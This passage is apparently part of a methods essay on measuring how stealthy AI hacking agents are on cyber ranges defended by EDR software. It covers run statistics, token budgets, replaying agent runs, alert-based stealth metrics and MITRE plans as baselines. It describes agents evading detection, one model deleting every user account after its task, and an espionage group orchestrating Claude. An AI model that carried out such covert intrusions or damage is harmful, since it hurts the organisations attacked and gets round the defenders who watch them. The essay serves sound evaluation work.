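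Timing matters most when there is a live defender. Suppose the engineering firm's defender changes the administrator's password 20 minutes into the run. If the model responds slowly that day, the agent may not find the old password until after the change. The attack then fails, even though the agent made the same choices as in a faster run.

### Three results on The Last Ones

Results can vary considerably between attempts, as they do on AISI's range The Last Ones. The range has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without credentials and must reach a protected database, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows how many attempts completed all 32 steps, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate.

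| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what AI can do. Testers who record only the name "Mythos Preview" would not know which result to compare theirs with.

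GPT-5.5's count is slightly uncertain. The Decoder's report on AISI's first results for the model gives 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 without explaining the change. One success more or less matters with so few runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 of 10 is already wide, at about 3 to 56 per cent.

The number of steps completed is more informative than whether an attempt succeeded. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, so most of its seven failed attempts must have got well into the network. But the steps aren't equally difficult, and testers can count them only because AISI planned the path.

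### What ten runs can support

The interval for 3 of 10 contains every success rate that could plausibly have produced that result. If the true rate were 6.7 per cent, an agent would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times in ten. If it were 65 per cent, the agent would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three times or fewer. Those two rates are the ends of the interval. For k successes in n runs, the lower limit L and upper limit U solve these equations:

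P(k or more successes, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

When every run succeeds, the upper limit is 100 per cent and the first equation becomes simple. The chance of n successes in a row is L<sup>n</sup>, so:

L = 0.025<sup>1/n</sup>

Constantin counted 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate, L, is 0.025<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 74 per cent, so the result is compatible with an agent that fails one run in four.

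The same formula works in reverse for an agent that fails in all n runs, giving an upper limit of 1 − 0.025<sup>1/n</sup> on its success rate. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 31 per cent. To bring the upper limit below 5 per cent, testers would need 72 failures in a row. This matters for safety decisions because a criminal who can make 20 attempts may need only one success.

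The later Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but that difference could easily be luck. If both had the same chance of success, two sets of ten runs with nine successes between them would differ by three or more about 37 per cent of the time. AISI does have other evidence of improvement, because the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did.

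Comparing intervals by eye can also make a real difference look like chance. The intervals for 3 successes in 10 runs and 9 in 10 overlap between about 55 and 65 per cent, yet if the two agents had equal success rates, a gap that large would arise only about 2 per cent of the time. It's better to test the difference directly. Testers would need about 42 runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

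Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points. But each of their runs contains 500 tasks, so nine runs amount to 4,500 attempts. One run on a cyber range gives a single success or failure, and it may take most of a day.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. This difference is hard to attribute to luck, because both models attacked the same range. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower limit of 74 per cent is also above the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's upper limit of 65 per cent, but those results come from different ranges, so they can't be used to measure the gap between the models. At most, they suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger, since AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder.

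Testers can make an agent look better by reporting only its best run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, includes an expense-claim task. Two models had the same best score on it, 0.80, but one of them scored lower in all its other runs.

The right success rate also depends on the question. If testers pick three of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's ten runs at random, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one succeeded and a less than 1 per cent chance that all three did. The first figure suits an attacker who needs to get in only once, and the second suits one who needs to succeed every time. But the first figure assumes that each attempt starts afresh, whereas a real firm doesn't reset its network after a failed attack and may have noticed the first attempt.

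Exact intervals are reliable only if testers choose the number of runs in advance. If they stop as soon as the result looks good, the interval will be too favourable. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that avoids this by stopping once an estimate reaches a preset precision or more runs no longer change it. In trials on public benchmarks, the software cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent. It requires more data when an agent's estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent, because a single rare success may be what testers need to find. The savings would probably be smaller on a cyber range, where testers can rarely plan many runs.

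### The token budget changes the result

A confidence interval doesn't account for a limit that testers imposed on every run, such as a token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, both Mythos Preview checkpoints would have scored 0 of 10, the same as a model with almost no hacking ability. Three separate runs of 10 million tokens wouldn't have helped, because each would have started from the beginning.

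The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens, and even that may be too few. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on the range, and three were still improving at the limit. The other two had levelled off, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, at a low level and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one. But in AISI's April test, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. The two checkpoints may use extra tokens differently, but each curve averages only a few runs, so the difference could also be chance.

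McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets and reporting performance as a curve over the number of tokens used. Testers should also keep the number of runs equal along the curve. In AISI's April chart, the results for three older models are averages of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, so a bend in the curve at that point could come from the change of sample.

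AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers shorter hacking tasks, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes a larger increase in budget than the last. Testers therefore have to choose between a few long runs, which show what an agent can eventually do, and many short ones, which give a more precise but less interesting estimate of what it can do on a small budget.

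In a stealth test, a larger budget could raise an agent's chance of being detected as well as its chance of reaching the goal, so testers need to record both outcomes at each budget.

### When the defence product changes

Statistics also can't correct for runs that affect each other. Prinos and Brush showed how difficult it is to prevent this with commercial EDR software. Over nine days, they ran 20 attacks on a lab of eight machines defended by Microsoft Defender XDR. The attacks came from NodeZero, a commercial product that carries out penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) without human direction.

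Defender also keeps records in Microsoft's cloud, so restoring the lab's machines couldn't clear old alerts, and those alerts led Defender to cut off later attacks. After each experiment, the researchers' software removed the security settings that the experiment had added to the machines. In the cloud, it closed open alerts and incidents, reconnected isolated machines and reset their risk scores.

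Microsoft provided no way for a program to release user accounts that Defender had restricted, so someone had to release them by hand in Defender's web portal. If that person forgot, the next attacker would find an account blocked because of a previous attacker's actions.

The reset also couldn't keep Defender's own behaviour constant. In an attack on 18 May, Defender's automated response produced 111 blocking events. On 20 May, with the same settings, it produced 991, including kinds of block that hadn't appeared before. Prinos and Brush attribute the increase to changes in the automated response.

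That explanation is plausible, but the two attacks don't prove it. Both took place in the first two of four pairs of experiments, before the researchers introduced the full cloud clean-up, so leftover alerts may explain some of the increase. NodeZero also varies the order and timing of its actions, so the two attacks weren't identical.

The fourth pair is better evidence that the clean-up didn't make the defence stable. The first attack led to 71 blocking events and a later one to 924. Between the two attacks, the AI system choosing Defender's settings had only left one protection switched off, which was its default. Even here, the attacker's choices or alerts from the first attack could have contributed to the difference.

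Prinos and Brush removed one source of change by switching off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, which Microsoft updates on its own schedule. This made the test easier to control but less realistic, because customers can use that protection. They accepted some of the remaining change as unavoidable.

Testers who can't stop a product from changing can keep the change from favouring one attacker. If they run agent A on 18 May and agent B on 20 May, B may look weaker because Defender has become more aggressive. If they mix the two agents' runs in random order, both face the same mixture of conditions. They should also start every run from an equivalent account. In the Defender study, the automated response restricted essentially only the account NodeZero used to enter the network.

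### Recording a run and replaying it

Testers can record what an agent did, even though they can't make it repeat the run. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff examined records of 6,390 test runs and found problems such as broken tools and models that refused to do the task. A run that fails because a tool broke is weak evidence about the attacker's ability, but a count of successes doesn't distinguish it from other failures.

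A detailed recording can also become a script. Suppose an agent copies the bid prices from the forgotten backup, the EDR software doesn't detect it, and the vendor writes a new detection rule. Testers can check the rule with a program that restores the range and resends the agent's recorded commands in the same order. Without the recording, they would have to rerun the agent until it happened to choose the backup again. Testers can also replay the attack against ten products and compare the results action by action, as MITRE does with its plans.

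A login session or machine address may change each time the range restarts, so the replay program has to fill in the new values, much as Caldera fills in the blanks in its commands. It should also keep the original pauses. Without the model's processing time, an attack that took 15 hours may finish in minutes, and password guesses that were hours apart would arrive in a burst, which EDR software is more likely to notice.

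Like any script, the replay can't react if the new rule blocks access to the backup. The vendor can therefore use it to check whether its product detects that particular attack, but not whether the product would stop the agent. Testing that requires new runs with the agent in control.

Testers could combine the two methods by replaying the attack up to the moment of the block, giving the agent the recorded history, and letting it continue from there ten times. This would show how the agent usually responds to that block, without the variation from earlier choices. It would work only if they could also restore the defence product to the same point, which the Defender study suggests may be difficult.

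Results also depend on which recorded runs testers replay. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and testers replay only the quickest success, they treat an unusual run as the standard attack. Replaying several runs, including failures, gives a fairer picture of what the product would face.

A replay, like any scripted attack, can produce different results on different days. If Defender restricts an account on 20 May that it left alone on 18 May, every later step that needs the account will fail, even though the script hasn't changed. Scripted runs therefore still vary, but less than agent runs, because the script fixes the attacker's choices and only the range and the defence product can change. This also makes scripts useful for checking whether the product's behaviour has drifted.

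## How can stealth be scored without a list of planned steps?

When testers run a MITRE plan, they can roughly measure an attack's stealth by the share of steps a product detects, with a smaller share meaning a stealthier attack. This works only because the plan fixes the number of steps.

An AI agent decides how many actions to take. If it lists the same folder 200 times and the EDR software doesn't flag this, the share of its actions that are detected falls, although the attack is no harder to notice. This can also happen by accident, when an agent gets stuck and improves its score by repeating harmless commands.

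### Three attacks on the engineering firm

In this invented example, a script and two agents try to steal the engineering firm's bid prices. An action counts as detected if it raises an alert, and the security team needs 30 minutes after the first alert to respond. The testers let every attack run to the end and work out afterwards when the team would have stepped in.

| | Script | Agent A | Agent B |
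|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 40 | 400 | 60 |
| Detected actions | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| Share detected | 75% | 5% | 15% |
| First alert | Minute 5 | Minute 8 | Minute 100 |
| Response | Minute 35 | Minute 38 | Minute 130 |
| Goal reached | Minute 120 | Minute 180 | Minute 110 |
| Goal before response? | No | No | Yes |

Agent A has by far the lowest detected share, but the team would respond more than two hours before it reached the prices. Only Agent B would reach them before the team responded. If 340 of Agent A's actions were harmless repeats that raised no alerts, its detected share without them would be 20/60, or 33 per cent, more than twice Agent B's.

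The outcome also depends on the 30-minute delay. Defenders have from the first alert until the attacker reaches its goal to respond, which is 115 minutes for the script, 172 for Agent A and 10 for Agent B. A team that responds in five minutes stops all three, while one that takes two hours stops only Agent A. If testers publish this margin, each organisation can compare it with its own response time.

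For the agents, the calculation is partly a prediction, because Agent A might find another route after minute 38. Testers need some runs with a live defender to find out whether it would.

### Which alert counts as the first?

Time to first alert is the time from the attacker's first action to the first alert the attack causes. It is simple and doesn't depend on the number of actions, but testers have to decide what counts as an alert. According to the vendor Palo Alto Networks, the evaluators in one of MITRE's rounds for managed services used the time of the first relevant email instead of the product's alert, because nobody could alter the email's timestamp later. An email may arrive well after the product's alert, but it is better evidence that somebody knew about the attack.

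Many alerts never reach that point. Forrester notes that products with hundreds of alerts in the 2025 round may hide some from the main console because they rate them as medium or low priority. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of real security operations centres in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent of these, roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. If Agent A's alert at minute 8 goes unread, the response never starts and the agent gets the prices. Testers should therefore also record when an analyst opened the alert. MITRE changed its 2025 detection test to favour alerts that give analysts useful context, partly to reduce this overload.

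EDR software that raises an alert about everything will also have a very short time to first alert. Statisticians who study how quickly detectors respond to a change deal with this by reporting two averages, as Miyagawa and Ebihara explain in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026). One is the delay between a real change and its detection, and the other is the time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Making a detector more sensitive usually shortens both.

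Testers can measure the second average by running the range with ordinary activity and no attacker. Suppose the firm's software raises a false alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance of at least one in the first eight minutes is then 1 − e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 55 per cent. If testers counted any alert as a detection, Agent A's detection at minute 8 could easily be a false alarm.

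*ZERO-APT* (2026), a paper on AI attackers and AI defenders, reports false positives alongside attack success for this reason. Its weakest defender had a false-positive rate of 47.8 per cent and its strongest 2.7 per cent, so the strongest wasn't just raising alarms indiscriminately. But both rates exclude rounds with no alarm, so they don't show how many attacks each defender missed.

### Alerts per milestone

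Another measure divides the number of alerts by the number of milestones the attacker reaches, so repeating harmless commands no longer improves the score. The firm's testers might choose four milestones: finding the server, obtaining the administrator's credentials, logging in and copying the file. If each detected action raises one alert, the script causes 7.5 alerts per milestone, Agent A causes 5 and Agent B causes 2.25.

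But the choice of milestones can penalise an unexpected route. If Agent B copies the prices from the forgotten backup, it might reach only two of the four milestones. Its nine alerts would then give a score of 4.5, almost as bad as Agent A's. Milestones work best when every route has to pass through them, and in a range without a planned path the goal may be the only such milestone. The measure also ignores timing, although one early alert can end an attack and ten late ones may not matter. Some products combine related alerts into a single case, so the same attack can score differently against two products that detected the same activity.

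### Success before the response

The measure closest to the definition of stealth used here is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches its goal before defenders respond. It combines ability and stealth, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing. But an agent that beats the response by 20 seconds counts the same as one that beats it by an hour. Like any success rate, the measure also takes many runs to estimate.

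In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) use a related measure, the "safe success rate", which is the share of runs in which an agent completes a hacking task without careless behaviour that could expose it. They ran eight models on 14 small tasks, with 771 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, at 53.8 per cent. GLM 5.2 completed the task in more of its runs, 87 per cent, but 36 per cent of its runs were both successful and careless.

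The results also show why testers shouldn't score stealth on successful runs alone. Trinity Large Thinking had the best average stealth score when it succeeded, but it completed only 41 per cent of its runs, and its safe success rate of 34.8 per cent tied for the lowest.

StealthBench doesn't establish whether a security team would have noticed any of these agents. Three language models judged the record of each run, with no EDR software involved, and nobody has yet compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The judges were unanimous on 88 per cent of runs, but all three were also among the models being tested and may make the same mistakes. They also penalised damage that might not raise an alert. For example, in one run GPT-5.6 Sol deleted all five user accounts after completing the task.

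The instructions never mentioned stealth, so the scores measure how stealthily the models act by default, not how stealthily they can act. A different mix of tasks could also produce very different rates, because every run of one task was a safe success and no run of four others was.

### Runs that end without an alert

Undetected runs have no time to first alert. If testers leave these runs, the stealthiest ones, out of the average, the agent looks easier to detect than it is. For instance, the median detection time of 30 minutes in Balassone and colleagues' tests excludes four attacks that the defenders never noticed.

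Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least that long, and they call such observations censored. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) applied the methods they use, known as survival analysis, to intrusion detection. The main tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve. In a stealth test, it estimates S(t), the probability that an attack is still undetected at time t:

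S(t) = product of (1 − d<sub>j</sub>/n<sub>j</sub>) over all detection times t<sub>j</sub> up to t

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the number of runs detected at time t<sub>j</sub>, and n<sub>j</sub> is the number still going undetected just before it.

Suppose an agent makes five runs with a three-hour limit. Defenders detect three of them, at minutes 20, 60 and 120. The fourth reaches the goal undetected at minute 90 and ends, and the fifth is still undetected at minute 180. The curve falls to 4/5, or 0.8, at minute 20. At minute 60, one of the four remaining runs is detected, so the curve falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. At minute 120, one of the two remaining runs is detected, so it falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3.

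The average for the three detected runs is 67 minutes. The area under the curve up to minute 180 also accounts for the other two runs and gives an estimated average of 106 minutes. Even that is probably too low, because nobody knows how long the last run would have stayed undetected. Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that, under their assumptions, cutting runs short biases the ordinary average at least as much as the estimate from the curve.

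One of those assumptions is that the reason a run ends is unrelated to how detectable it is. A fixed time limit meets this condition, but reaching the goal may not, since a quick attack leaves defenders less time to notice it. The curve treats the run that succeeded at minute 90 as if it had continued with the same risk of detection as the others. As a result, it estimates that 70 per cent of runs were detected by minute 180, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

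For a stealth test, it is safer to plot three shares over time: runs detected, runs that reached the goal undetected, and runs still going. In this example they end at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and calculating them requires no assumption about what a successful attacker would have done next.

### Rebuilding the ground truth

Every measure that uses alerts requires testers to know which alerts the attack caused. With an agent, they have to find out afterwards by matching the record of its actions with the defence's telemetry. If the agent logged in to the firm's server at 10:42, they look in the telemetry for a login to that server at about that time.

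Prinos and Brush automated this for their 20 attacks on machines defended by Microsoft Defender. Their software first labels each of the attacker's actions with an ATT&CK technique and tactic. It flags actions that succeeded even though an active security rule should have stopped them, and notes what each action led to, such as further compromised machines. It then lists the security rules relevant to the technique, adds the credentials and sessions the attacker was using, and classifies the action by its stage in the attack. Finally, it searches for Defender events on the same machine within a time window that allows for delays and clock differences, and rebuilds a graph of the attack from the matched records.

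Timing is one source of error. For some rules, Defender reports each process at most once an hour and gives the time of the first event. The two rules the researchers studied never logged a block within a minute of a matching attack action, and the median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. A time window wide enough to include such events would also catch unrelated activity. An error of this size could reverse the result for Agent B. If its first alert really came at minute 76 instead of minute 100, the response would come at minute 106, four minutes before the agent reached the prices.

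The software can also match an alert to the wrong cause. A rule against credential theft fired 55 times during attacks that included 370 attempts to extract credentials, but the researchers found that ordinary Windows processes had triggered most of those alerts. The rule's detection rate may therefore be far below the 15 per cent obtained by dividing 55 by 370. Defender also had no matching record for two of the 15 actions in the attacker's log that the defence had apparently blocked.

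Even the total number of events depends on the matching. The tables for single attacks contained between 560 and 4,260 events, although the attacker logged only about 2,388 actions across all 20 attacks. In one experiment, the share of events that Defender prevented rose from 2.6 to 15.4 per cent between the first attack and the last. Much of that increase came from the total falling from 1,790 to 560, since the number prevented rose only from about 47 to 86.

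Alerts that match nothing in the record of the attack are also hard to score. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which replays recorded attacks to test AI analysts, counts every such alert as benign. This rule is practical, but if the record has a gap, a correct alert counts as a false alarm and the attacker looks stealthier than it was. Even established datasets have such gaps. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) had to add several missing periods of attack activity to existing labels, including one in which the attacker stole data. It also deleted a labelled period that began 50 minutes before the earliest reported attack.

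Testers can estimate how many matches between alerts and attacker actions are coincidences by shifting the timestamps in the attacker's log by several hours and matching again. Any alert that still matches an action was not caused by that action.

### Is the ATT&CK technique a better unit?

Testers could calculate what share of an agent's techniques the defence detected. Counting techniques instead of actions would stop repetition from improving the score, because 80,000 password guesses would count as one technique.

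Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules of three commercial products. Carbon Black had rules for 55 per cent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, Splunk for 52 per cent and Elastic for 48 per cent. Rules rated high risk covered only 25 per cent of the techniques in Splunk and 26 per cent in Elastic. For 53 techniques, none of the three products had a rule, often because the techniques cannot be detected reliably or take place outside the monitored machines. An agent that uses one of these may go undetected without any particular skill.

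A product with a rule for a technique can still miss an attack that uses a different procedure to carry out that technique. Products also label the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows network tool, but Elastic labels it as communication with the attacker's server and Splunk as data theft. For 37 threats that at least two products had rules for, the products agreed on only 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5 per cent. MITRE staff told the researchers that this variety might not be a problem, which may be true when the labels are used to explain an attack to an analyst. But when they are used for scoring, the result can depend on whose labels the testers choose.

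Technique counts are also a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and compared it with the number of techniques the account had used. The correlation was 0.27, so technique counts explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores.

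The account with the highest score belonged to an espionage operation that used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The operation stood out for its orchestration, which has no entry in ATT&CK. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools so that it could carry out one stage after another and choose its next actions, while people kept control of the main decisions.

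The evidence for orchestration comes largely from that one case, and Anthropic designed the risk score itself. The score measures risk rather than stealth, because Anthropic could see what the accounts asked Claude to do but not which alerts went off in the victims' networks. Even so, a list of techniques clearly omits the order in which an attacker uses them and how quickly it moves from one to the next, which can determine whether it finishes before anyone responds.

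### Scoring progress from the defence's records

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) avoids counting either actions or techniques. It scores how far a model gets through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network. The testers verify each stage with network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model gets no credit for a success it only claims. The index averages this score with another for finding software flaws:

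Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + attack progress score) / 2

Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, which average to an index of 80, well ahead of Grok-4.5 at 49. Because the index averages two scores, it can hide differences that matter in an intrusion. For example, Kimi K3 had a higher index than Claude Opus 4.8 (38 to 36), although it scored lower on attack progress (38 to 50).

The index uses the defence's records to measure progress, not stealth. A model that sets off every alarm while taking control of the network would still get full marks. Booz Allen Hamilton instructed some models to be stealthy, and one of OpenAI's general models refused while a version tuned for security work complied. Testers need to count such refusals separately, because a refused run doesn't show how stealthy the model could be.

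The company also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells security technology to the US government, and in its report it calls for binding deadlines for proving that critical infrastructure is ready, a national testing programme and faster adoption of AI defences. The company doesn't publish how many points each stage earns or how many times it repeated each test, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

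Testers could use the same logs to measure stealth. If they recorded the first alert in each run and the stage the model had reached 30 minutes later, they could distinguish a model that took over the network after hours of ignored alerts from one that did so before anyone had time to respond.

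## Can MITRE emulation plans serve as a human baseline for AI stealth?

A tester who uses a MITRE plan as a baseline for an AI agent may be making any of three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the plan shows whether the defence is working, how another attacker fares with the same goal and similar techniques, or how well skilled people stay hidden. The plans can support the first claim and, with some work, the second, but not the third.

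Suppose a MITRE plan, adapted to the engineering firm's network, triggers its first alert at minute 5, and an AI agent triggers its first at minute 100. The plan's alert shows that the EDR software was running and could detect an intrusion. If both attackers started from the same workstation and had the same target file, the 95-minute gap is also evidence about the agent's choices. But the gap doesn't show that the agent is stealthier than a human hacker, because no human hacker was trying to hide in either test.

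### Why testers would choose a MITRE plan

MITRE's emulation plans are public, so another team can run the same attack and check a company's claim that its AI agent is stealthy. A company that wrote its own baseline script could make it easy to detect, which would make the agent look stealthy by comparison.

The plans are also well documented. Each plan in the ATT&CK Evaluations library includes a summary of whom the group attacks, how and why, and cites public intelligence. A tester who doubts that the real group would take a certain step can look up the report behind it. The research takes a lot of work (MITRE's developers worked through Blind Eagle's decompiled code, for example), and few teams that test AI agents would have the resources to repeat it.

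Once a plan works on a range, rerunning it costs little because testers don't have to pay model fees or hackers. They can load the machine-readable version into Caldera and run the whole attack or a single part of it.

### Checking that the defence works

A MITRE plan can serve as a positive control in a stealth test, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory tests alongside patients' blood. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the whole batch. Similarly, if a 40-step intrusion raises no alerts, something is wrong with the defence, and an agent's undetected run against it is not evidence of stealth.

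Such a check would have helped in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, where one AI defender never noticed the attacker because it was monitoring the wrong part of the network. A pass would have been less reassuring, because an AI defender can behave differently in the next session. Testers would have to repeat the check or treat the result as evidence about the monitoring tools alone.

MITRE's plans are designed to exercise detection, so they do little to hide the attacker's activity. This is a common objection to them, but it is an advantage for checking an alarm, because the check requires activity that should trigger it.

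A plan can also show whether a product has changed between runs. Because their attacker varied its actions from run to run, Prinos and Brush couldn't rule it out as a cause of the ninefold jump in Microsoft Defender's automatic blocks, as they could have with a fixed script.

Suppose testers run a 40-step script several times in quick succession to learn how much the number of detected steps normally varies, then run it every morning and evening. The product detects 30 steps on Monday morning, Monday evening and Tuesday morning, but 38 on Tuesday evening. If that increase exceeds the normal variation, the defence or the range has changed, since the script hasn't, and the testers should analyse Tuesday's agent runs separately.

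The script has to trigger the part of the product that changes. Microsoft's automated response made all but 51 of the 4,758 blocks that Prinos and Brush counted after their baseline attacks. The other 51 came from rules that they or their AI defenders had switched on. Those rules covered credential theft and remote commands, while the automated response acted mainly on lateral movement and data collection. A check script that only stole credentials could have given steady results while the automated response became nine times as active. A MITRE plan is better suited because it runs from initial access to data theft. It should also start from the same account as the agents.

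The alerts the check leaves behind may make the test harder for the next agent, so testers have to clear them before that agent starts.

### Comparing an agent with a plan

Testers can't compare an agent's result directly with MITRE's published scores, because MITRE obtained those scores on its own network and under its own rules. Vendors could also change settings during the test, and Prinos and Brush note that the public results don't disclose what was changed. A fair comparison requires running the plan again on the range where the agent will be tested, against the same defence.

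Adapting a plan to a new target takes some rewriting. For example, the Scattered Spider plan hides emails about AirByte, a program the engineering firm may not use. The testers can drop the step or write an equivalent for another program. Either choice may change how easily the defence notices the attack, so the testers should publish their version of the plan with the result.

Vendors have already seen the plan, and rerunning it doesn't solve that problem. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, described the test as a chance for vendors to upgrade their products, both in preparation for it and after seeing their results. These upgrades are good for customers, but they make the plan a poor comparison. A product may easily detect the published attack and miss an equally noisy one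 that its developers have never seen. An agent would then look stealthier than the plan merely because its attack was new.

Testers can remove the advantage of familiarity by writing an unpublished variant that has the same goal and techniques but uses different procedures. However, a change of procedure alone can make products miss a technique, as happened with data archiving in MITRE's 2022 round. If a product misses more steps in the variant than in the published plan, its developers may have tuned it to that plan, or the new procedures may be harder to detect.

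The plan may also be in the AI model's training data, since the library is public text of the kind that developers train language models on. If testers copy MITRE's network along with the plan, an agent might have memorised which machine holds the useful credentials, and the speed and stealth of its attack would come from memory. Changing the names, passwords and layout makes this less likely. An unpublished variant also helps here, because an agent can't have memorised it.

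A plan also has an advantage because the people who wrote it built the network. Its script already has the addresses and goes straight to the right machine. An agent normally has to search for that machine, and its scans may set off thousands of alerts.

A MITRE plan is quieter than a real intruder in that it doesn't search the network realistically, but it is probably noisier in other ways because it wasn't written to avoid every alert. Nobody has measured either effect, so testers can't correct for them. They can reduce the first by giving the AI agent a map of the network or by adding a realistic search to the script.

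The baseline also depends on which plan is used. Clancy told Poireault that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and doesn't always get the balance right, so an agent that outperforms the 2022 plan may not outperform the 2025 plan. Anyone who claims that an agent is "stealthier than a MITRE plan" therefore needs to name the plan, and the claim is stronger if it holds for several.

### When the stealth belongs to the tool

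The software that testers use to run a plan can matter more than the plan itself. Orbinato, Feliciano and colleagues (2023), in *Laccolith*, ran Caldera on Windows machines protected by five antivirus products. They used Caldera's twelve standard attack profiles and their own ransomware profile, for a total of 79 actions.

Nine of the 13 profiles finished undetected on every machine. Most of these gathered information about the machine or collected files. The products flagged only five actions, all intrusive, such as stealing credentials. One product, Avira, flagged just one of the five. The products might have flagged more actions if every profile had run to the end, but a profile usually stopped at its first flagged action, so its later actions went untested.

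However, the study's abstract concludes that Caldera can't evade detection, and Holm and Helgeson summarise the study as showing that all the products detected most of Caldera's actions. The products did detect every attempt to install Caldera's implant. Installation failed in all 20 attempts against each product, so the results for the profiles assume that the implant was already in place.

Caldera can therefore look conspicuous or fairly discreet, depending on whether testers count the installation of its implant. Orbinato and colleagues also tried disguising the implant with a separate tool, without changing the attack plan. About 5 of 20 installations then got past Microsoft's antivirus, although the researchers had to approve a Windows warning by hand.

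The researchers' own emulator, Laccolith, ran 19 actions in four profiles, and none of the five products detected any of them. But Laccolith works through the software that hosts the virtual machines, which the organisers of an exercise control and an ordinary intruder in the network doesn't. Its profiles were also different from Caldera's. Laccolith avoided detection mainly because of the access the researchers gave it, so the result isn't evidence of a more skilful attack.

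The experiment dates from 2023, and vendors have changed their products since, but its lesson for comparisons with AI still applies. If the script arrives through an implant that every product recognises and the agent arrives through a remote login, the agent may appear stealthier before it has made any decisions. Both should enter the network in the same way, or the testers should exclude entry from the score.

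Caldera's set of actions also makes it a doubtful stand-in for a careful attacker. Holm and Helgeson count 2,157 actions available to it, 1,616 of them from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small detection tests. They note that many of these, such as opening the Windows calculator with elevated rights, serve only to leave traces for a detector to find.

Their own experiment also shows that an alert count means little by itself. Four emulators attacked the same range and produced similar numbers of serious alerts, except that Caldera raised significantly more when it started with elevated rights. Yet Lore took over almost every machine and two of the others took over none, so alert counts alone would make these three look about equally stealthy.

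### A script written to stay hidden

A fixed script can be hard to detect. In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) designed four attacks to attract as little attention as possible. Each began with a malicious file like one an employee might receive through a link in an email. The updated paper reports 112 attacks, four against each of 28 products. More than half succeeded, and most of those raised no alert.

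CrowdStrike's product let three of the four through silently, though the company's product had recorded most of the substeps in MITRE's 2020 round. For the 2022 round, Shen and colleagues found that roughly 95 per cent or more of products had visibility of half of the attack steps.

MITRE counted what a product recorded during a long intrusion, whereas Karantzas and Patsakis tested only whether the first step of an attack succeeded. A product that missed that step might have detected what came next, and no security team was watching. The gap between their figures therefore can't be used to measure how much vendors gain from knowing MITRE's plans, but it does show that a good result against a published plan doesn't reliably predict how a product will handle an attack designed to get past it.

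An emulation plan doesn't react as a human would, but that doesn't make it noisy. Karantzas and Patsakis's scripted attacks evaded most of the products they tested, even though nobody changed the attacks in response to the defence. How noisy a plan is depends largely on what its designers were trying to do.

The results went out of date quickly. SentinelOne's product at first missed three of the four attacks, and a later version blocked all four. A human baseline based on the first result would have been wrong as soon as customers installed the update. Testers need to run the baseline and the agent against the same version, ideally in the same week.

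### What a plan leaves out of human skill

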